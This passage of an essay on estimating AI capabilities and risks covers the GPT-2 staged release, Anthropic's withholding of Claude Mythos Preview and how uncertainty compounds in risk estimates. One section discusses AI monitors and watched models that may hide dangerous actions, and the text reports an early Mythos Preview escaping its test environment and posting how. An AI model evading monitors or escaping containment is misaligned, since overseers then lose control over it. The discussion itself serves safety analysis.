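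Bowman's other reason is that the largest effects of AI, good and bad, will come from systems that work well, and governments and researchers need to begin technical and legal work long before those systems arrive. They will struggle to persuade anyone to pay for it if experts keep saying that current systems hardly work. Bowman calls the arguments that highly capable AI could cause a catastrophe inconclusive, but thinks that even a small risk of a global catastrophe would justify a dramatic response. An accurate account of current systems would be useful whether or not these fears are founded. If they are unfounded, he thinks researchers should correct them, since the money could go elsewhere and regulators might otherwise block valuable uses.

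None of this is a defence of hype, which Bowman says can encourage reckless deployment.

One reply is that understatement usefully offsets exaggeration. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) calls it a reasonable and necessary caution against the exaggerations of both enthusiasts and people who predict catastrophe. It agrees with Bowman that understatement has limited value, partly because failures on tricky examples can distract from acceptable results in ordinary use. The two also offset each other only if readers hear both and know how far each is wrong. A hospital manager who reads one alarming article and one brochure has no reason to think the truth lies halfway between them.

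Bowman's account of researchers' motives is also open to doubt. They may disparage existing systems for reasons unrelated to hype, such as making their own improvement look larger. One paper he discusses cited Bender and Koller to justify a new training technique, though the technique did not address the problem they had described. In a later audit, Gringras and Salahshoor found outdated models throughout the literature, but they did not find that papers with negative conclusions used older ones. This supports Bowman's complaint about old evidence more than the idea that researchers choose such evidence to be pessimistic.

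The claim about credibility is plausible but untested. Bowman describes no operator who ignored a true warning because of an earlier false one. Operators who profit from a harmful system may ignore even accurate critics, so honesty might gain critics little with them. It would still help with courts and regulators, which have less to lose by listening.

Bowman's argument counts against the proposal only if people present a cautious assumption as a finding. If Larch scored 80 percent, it is consistent to say "We will plan as if Larch gets 77 percent of these questions right," but not "Larch can't answer medical questions." Readers can easily mistake the assumption for a finding once someone else quotes the figure, so careful writers should state what the figure is for. Bowman suggests that anyone who reports a model's failure should say what kind of model it was, whether it was much weaker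 than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. He deliberately proposes no matching rule for successes, because developers try to keep successes in their next model and get rid of failures.

### GPT-2 and the cost of a false alarm

Developers can lose credibility by calling a harmless system dangerous, just as critics can by calling a working one useless. The usual example is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and could write a page of coherent text. But it often took several tries to get a good sample, and the model sometimes described fires burning under water.

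In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was releasing only a much smaller version of GPT-2 and a technical paper because it was worried about people using the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. It called the decision an experiment and said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". In May it released a larger version and gave the full model to selected partners, and in November it published the full model.

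By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged it could not know about every threat. Its partners had found that the model could be adapted to write extremist propaganda. In a survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for an already available version about half its size. Holding back the full model any longer would therefore have prevented little.

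People disagreed from the start about whether OpenAI was right to withhold its full language model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate. The Gradient also published the case for releasing everything. The EFF, a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without supporting its claims, whether or not withholding the model was right. Oren Etzioni, whose institute staged the release of a similar model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would need examples of how to handle risky research and that somebody had to create them.

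It is hard to tell whether GPT-2 was a false alarm, because the lack of visible misuse could mean that the model was harmless, that the delay helped, or that nobody detected the misuse. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* suggests that alternatives had probably made the full model less attractive by November. It also quotes the engineer Chip Huyen, who said in 2019 that staged release was not very useful for a model so easy to replicate, but might set a precedent.

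The damage to credibility is easier to see. People now remember OpenAI calling GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", though its announcement didn't use that phrase. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, critics brought up GPT-2 again. After Anthropic released a version with added safeguards, Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, accused the company of repeating an old routine and playing the media "like a fiddle".

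That accusation is unfair in one respect, because Anthropic had said in April that it would make models of this kind widely available once it had developed safeguards. It also provided much better evidence than OpenAI did in 2019. By its account, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks on known Firefox flaws, while the previous model produced two in several hundred attempts. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* found that security experts took the model's abilities seriously, though some doubted the most alarming claims. So the memory of GPT-2 did not stop specialists from recognising a real danger when they had evidence to examine. It may be harder to regain the trust of the public, who can't examine that evidence themselves.

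The expected-cost rule can include lost credibility. The standard is 1 percent when a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a false alarm also made officials 5 percentage points more likely to ignore the next warning, and that warning had a one in ten chance of being true, the false alarm's harm would rise from 1 unit by 0.05 × 0.1 × 99, or about 0.5, and the standard would rise to 1.5 percent. With an increase of 50 points instead of 5, the standard would be 5.7 percent. Even a large loss of credibility would then justify more restraint about weak evidence, but not silence until the danger was certain.

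### Systems that protect and endanger people at once

The proposal works best when a system either protects people or endangers them. A model for cyber defence does both.

Suppose a model will find either 100 or 500 flaws in a country's software, and nobody knows which. Each flaw it can find is worth $30,000 to defenders, who repair it, but also causes $10,000 in losses through misuse.

| | If it finds 100 flaws | If it finds 500 flaws | Lower figure for defence, higher for attack |
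|---|---|---|---|
| **Benefit to defenders** | $3 million | $15 million | $3 million |
| **Harm from misuse** | $1 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| **Net effect** | +$2 million | +$10 million | −$2 million |

The proposal would forbid the release even though it does good in both possible cases, because the proposal combines the benefit of a weak model with the harm of a strong one. On these assumptions, no such model exists. When one capability determines both the benefit and the harm, the decision maker should work out the net effect at each plausible capability level before choosing how cautious to be.

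The last column could still be realistic if attackers got more out of the model than defenders did. Attackers might have better tools, or they might need only one flaw while defenders need time to repair hundreds. Each group's results would then need a separate estimate. A developer can also separate defensive from offensive use, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it offered Mythos Preview to eleven partners and more than 40 other organisations for defensive work only. It could then estimate those organisations' gains separately from the likelihood of a leak.

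Suppose a developer uses one AI model to monitor another and stop dangerous actions. Suppose also that, over a million tasks, the watched model will attempt between 10 and 100 dangerous actions and the monitor will catch between 80 and 95 percent of them. The number that get through could be as low as 0.5, if there are 10 attempts and the monitor catches 95 percent, or as high as 20, if there are 100 attempts and it catches 80 percent.

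It makes sense to combine the pessimistic figures here, because they are likely to be true together. A more capable model may attempt more and hide it better. Separate estimates may even understate the problem if testers measured the monitor against a weaker model. The developer should test the monitor against the model it will watch, with that model trying to evade it. If the monitor is a copy of that model, raising the capability estimate for one also raises it for the other, and only testing them against each other shows which has the advantage.

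The developer may need to make two different assumptions about the monitor itself. A monitor trained to recognise plans for weapons might also help someone write them. The developer should assume that the monitor misses many plans when deciding how much to rely on it, and that it contains a lot of knowledge about weapons when deciding how well to protect it from theft.

An agent can also be both bad at its job and dangerous. Suppose the hospital lets Larch order supplies, and Larch completes only 60 percent of orders correctly. The manager should not rely on it to keep the ward stocked, but the hospital's computer staff can't infer from its poor results that it is safe to give it access to patient records, because deleting a database takes only one command. The Decoder reports that an early version of Mythos Preview escaped Anthropic's closed test environment, reached the internet and posted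 details of how it had done so.

Testers should therefore look for forbidden actions in failed runs as well as successful ones. In Anthropic's tests, the final Mythos Preview misbehaved less often than Opus 4.6, but its greater ability made the consequences of misbehavior worse. If it misbehaved half as often and each incident did ten times as much damage, expected damage would be five times as high.

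For agents, the hospital can often avoid making either estimate. If Larch cannot access patient records and needs a signature for every order above $500, the most harm it can do depends much less on how capable it is.

### How caution compounds

A risk estimate usually combines several cautious assumptions. To estimate the harm Larch could do, the safety team might multiply five figures: how many people will try to misuse it, what share will get past the safeguards, how much Larch will raise their chance of success, what share will obtain the materials, and how many people each attack would kill. Suppose the team sets each figure high enough that the true value has only a one in ten chance of exceeding it. If the five are independent, the chance that all five true values exceed the team's figures is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000.

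The chance that the overall estimate is too low is higher than one in 100,000, because total harm could exceed it if two of the figures were far higher than the team assumed and the others a little lower. To calculate that chance, the team needs to know how uncertain each figure is. Suppose that the cautious value of each is three times its median, and that each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

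| Chance that the true value exceeds each assumption | Overall estimate, compared with the median | Chance that the true harm is higher |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | The same | 50% |
| 28% | 12 times as high | 10% |
| 10% | 243 times as high | 0.2% |

A team that wants a one in ten chance of underestimating the total harm should therefore use milder assumptions, each with a 28 percent chance of being too low. If each assumption instead has a one in ten chance of being too low, the team's estimate is about 20 times higher than intended. The error shrinks if the five figures tend to be high together. If they always moved together, the true harm would exceed the highest estimate in the table one time in ten.

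Different people can add the same caution to an estimate without knowing it. Testers report an upper bound instead of a best estimate, the safety team adds a margin for better prompts, the company's board rounds up, and a regulator assumes that companies understate risks. Each step is reasonable alone, but nobody can tell how much caution the final figure contains. Similarly, a hospital that assumes the worst about a system's accuracy, its nurses' attention and the number of difficult cases may reject a tool that would almost certainly have helped.

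### Publishing one estimate instead

Alternatively, testers could publish a best estimate with its uncertainty, as Jeffrey recommended, and leave caution to the decision makers. Each decision maker would then account for the consequences of error once.

The calculation is simple if the loss from an error grows in proportion to its size. If each point of underestimation causes 19 times the loss of a point of overestimation, assuming the 95th percentile minimizes the expected loss, because 19/(19 + 1) is 0.95. If overestimation causes three times the loss, the best choice is the 25th percentile, and if the losses are equal, it is the median. Hospitals and safety teams would still often plan on opposite ends of the range, but each would move away from the median only as far as its own losses justified.

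This method also gives the right answer about the cyber model. If 100 flaws and 500 flaws are equally likely, releasing the model has an expected value of $6 million.

Testers may not have a credible range to publish. They can calculate the uncertainty due to a limited number of attempts, but not the uncertainty due to prompts and tools that nobody has tried, so any probability that covers those is partly a guess. They also need more than one estimate. Larch was right 60 percent of the time on the ward and 95 percent of the time for the outsiders, and an average of the two would mislead both the hospital and the safety team.

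Giving every decision maker discretion also has risks. A developer that considers only its own losses will give too little weight to harm to strangers, and outsiders would find it harder to check the probabilities it used than to check whether it followed a fixed rule. Readers may also ignore stated uncertainty, as they did in 2019 when OpenAI said it was not sure about its decision.

It therefore seems best to publish results and set-ups in full, and to use the opposite-directions rule as a default when nobody can defend a narrower range. Decision makers should apply the rule only once, to the final quantity that matters. They should not use it where the same capability drives both the benefit and the harm.

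Used this way, the rule would also give developers a reason to test more. If Larch's developer ran 500 attempts instead of 50 and 20 succeeded, the observed rate would still be 4 percent. But the figure for customers would rise from 0.7 to about 2.7 percent, and the figure for regulators would fall from 12.1 to about 5.8 percent. Both changes would help the developer, provided it had also searched properly for better set-ups.
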